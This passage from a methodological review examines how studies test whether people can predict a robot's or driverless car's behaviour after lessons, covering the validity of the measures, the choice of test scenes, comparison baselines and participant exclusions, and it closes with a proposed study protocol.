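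How well people's ratings match their performance depends on what they are asked. Dragan and Srinivasa asked people how expected, predictable and surprising HERB's actual motion was, and the combined rating correlated with accuracy at 0.73. This is unsurprising, since someone who expected a motion will both pick it and rate it highly. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, people's confidence in individual predictions was less informative, correlating with test difficulty at −0.36.

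General ratings of understanding are even less useful for comparing lessons. In Lee and colleagues' study, people rated their understanding lower in the harder skateboard game (3.34 out of 5) than in the delivery game (3.90). But the ratings did not differ significantly between teaching methods (p = 0.41), although regret did. People probably notice that a task is hard more easily than they notice what a lesson has left out.

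### Do the measures measure understanding?

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed combining four tests because the field had no standard one. People would describe how the robot makes decisions, select and weight its features, choose the best of several trajectories, and produce the best trajectory themselves. The four tests would count equally toward the total score.

In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tried four measures on people and used factor analysis to see which scores rose and fell together. She found two components: feature alignment, which is how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's, and policy alignment, which is how closely the resulting behaviour matches. A single total score can hide a large gap between the two.

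This may partly explain why studies disagree about whether to tell people the weights. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that direct information about the reward function was effective with both few and many features, while Lee found that it led to the worst predictions. Half of the total score proposed in 2021 concerns features and weights, which people can copy from such an explanation. Lee's regret score counted only the routes people drew.

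Sanneman and colleagues tested one measure of each kind by varying how accurate an explanation was. People saw simplified heat maps of the rewards on a five-by-five grid, then ranked features and drew a route. In an analysis of 45 people, both scores fell as the maps became less accurate. On two different grids, the correlations with the maps' error were −0.83 and −0.97 for the ranking scores, and −0.68 and −0.63 for the route scores. In a second task that used colours, the ranking scores still varied with the explanation's accuracy, but the route scores did not.

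Sanneman and colleagues point to the more complex display in the colour task. It may also matter that people can read a ranking almost directly off a heat map but have to plan a route. The ranking may then measure the quality of the map more than the person's ability to use it. Neither validation study shows that people with high scores behave more safely around a real robot.

(The term "reward alignment" also has another meaning. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use it for whether a reward function encodes what a stakeholder wants, which is separate from whether anyone can predict the robot.)

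Research on mental models more broadly has similar problems. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, found that researchers chose methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on theory, especially in work on explainable AI and on automated or driver-assistance vehicles. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one system, while others examined their theories about a whole class of systems. A test on one driverless car can mix the two, since a rider may correctly predict the car's behavior from her beliefs about driverless cars in general.

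Sanchez and colleagues list other ways to study mental models, including interviews, thinking aloud, drawing, card sorting and "teach-back", in which people explain the system to someone else. They warn that these methods rest on different assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare. A prediction test can't distinguish someone who infers the robot's objective from someone who copies a similar example. Asking for an explanation might reveal the difference, but it can also change how people reason.

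### Choosing the test situations

If the test scenes resemble the lesson, people can do well by remembering it. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also tested bottle positions that had not appeared in the lesson, but they used only two questions of each kind. With 25 people, that gives 50 answers per kind, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if all the answers are independent. A study needs more questions or more people to detect a failure to generalise.

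The mix of easy and hard tests can determine a study's main result. In the 2022 counterfactual study, researchers sorted possible environments into five groups by predicted difficulty and took equal numbers of tests from the first, third and fifth. People got 86%, 71% and 40% right, an average of 66%. If 80% of the tests had been easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, the same people would have averaged 81%. A different mix could even have changed which type of lesson scored best, because the counterfactual lessons raised scores on hard tests and lowered them on easy ones.

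No mix of test scenes is neutral, because a study needs everyday driving scenes to measure how often a rider will be surprised, and rare, dangerous ones to measure whether she will be surprised when surprise could be dangerous.

### Choosing the comparison

A lesson can look good because it was compared with a poor one. In Huang and colleagues' highway study, one sixth of the environments were merges, so 23% of random eight-demonstration lessons would contain no merge and 40% would contain at least two. A single random sequence, even the median one, is therefore an unreliable baseline.

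Random scenes from a designer's list also differ from ordinary experience. A third of the highway environments involved the other vehicle, which may be a far larger share than on a quiet commute, but a passenger may take hundreds of rides. A company deciding whether to offer a lesson would want to compare it with the same amount of time spent riding.

Giving every group the same number of demonstrations can handicap one method. In a 2022 study, researchers had to weaken their counterfactual algorithm in two games to make its lessons as long as the other methods' lessons. In 2024, Lee and colleagues matched only the median number of demonstrations and tests, so people who struggled could get more. Neither approach equalises time or effort, which studies should also report.

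Most studies give each person only one lesson, so differences between people add noise to comparisons between groups. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups of 27, about the size of Huang and colleagues' groups, will reliably detect only differences of at least 0.77 standard deviations. With 68 per group, as in Lee and colleagues' 2024 study, the minimum is 0.49. Sanneman and colleagues collected more data from each participant by using two scenarios with different reward functions, in a balanced order. They never showed anyone the same explanation twice.

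### Who takes part, and when

Most of the teaching studies tested people straight after the lesson, though Narayan ran a second test a day or so later. An immediate test can't show whether a rider would remember the lesson the following week. Sanneman and colleagues suggest adapting a human-factors technique in which researchers question people at several points during a task. This would also show whether people can use what they know when they are busy.

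Abstract shapes isolate what people learn from the demonstrations, but a worker on a real building site would already guess that a robot avoids mud, and that guess would usually help her. But people's existing expectations hindered them with HERB's less natural motion. Abstract shapes are therefore better for comparing lessons than for estimating how well people will predict a real robot.

Online recruitment makes large samples affordable, but researchers have to filter out inattentive participants, and the filter can exclude more people from some groups than from others. Huang and colleagues dropped the 30 people who could not name the car's two possible goals. People in the exact learner's group had seen only one demonstration, and therefore only one of the goals, before the test. The result of an attention check before the lesson would not have depended on which demonstrations people saw.

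In their 2024 study, Lee and colleagues excluded two of 70 people, both from the group that had the full loop. One had passed every diagnostic test and so never needed remedial teaching, and the other had needed unusually many demonstrations and tests. The exclusions are unlikely to have changed the result much, but keeping everyone in the group they joined is safer because exclusions like these remove the fastest and slowest learners from only one group. The sample was about 70% male with an average age of 32, so it may not represent older passengers.

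### A specification for a sound study

A study of lessons about a driverless car could work as follows.

1. Before recruiting, the researchers publish their main measure, their rules for exclusion and their planned analysis.
2. They recruit everyone over the same period and assign each person at random to the chosen lesson, a new random set of scenes of the same length, or ordinary driving that takes as long to watch. With 64 people per group, they could reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation.
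3. Everyone takes a short test before the lesson, on different scenes from those used later.
4. After the lesson, everyone predicts the car in about 20 scenes that appeared in none of the lessons. Half come from everyday traffic in its usual proportions, and half are rare scenes in which a wrong prediction could hurt someone. The researchers report the halves separately.
5. In each scene, people choose a manoeuvre, then a path, then give a probability that they are right. They also say whether they would take over.
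6. The researchers report accuracy, regret and the distance between the predicted and actual paths, and they don't count several answers from one person as independent evidence.
7. A week later, everyone takes another test with new scenes.
8. A smaller group repeats the test in a real car on a closed track, where the researchers can see what people do as well as what they predict.
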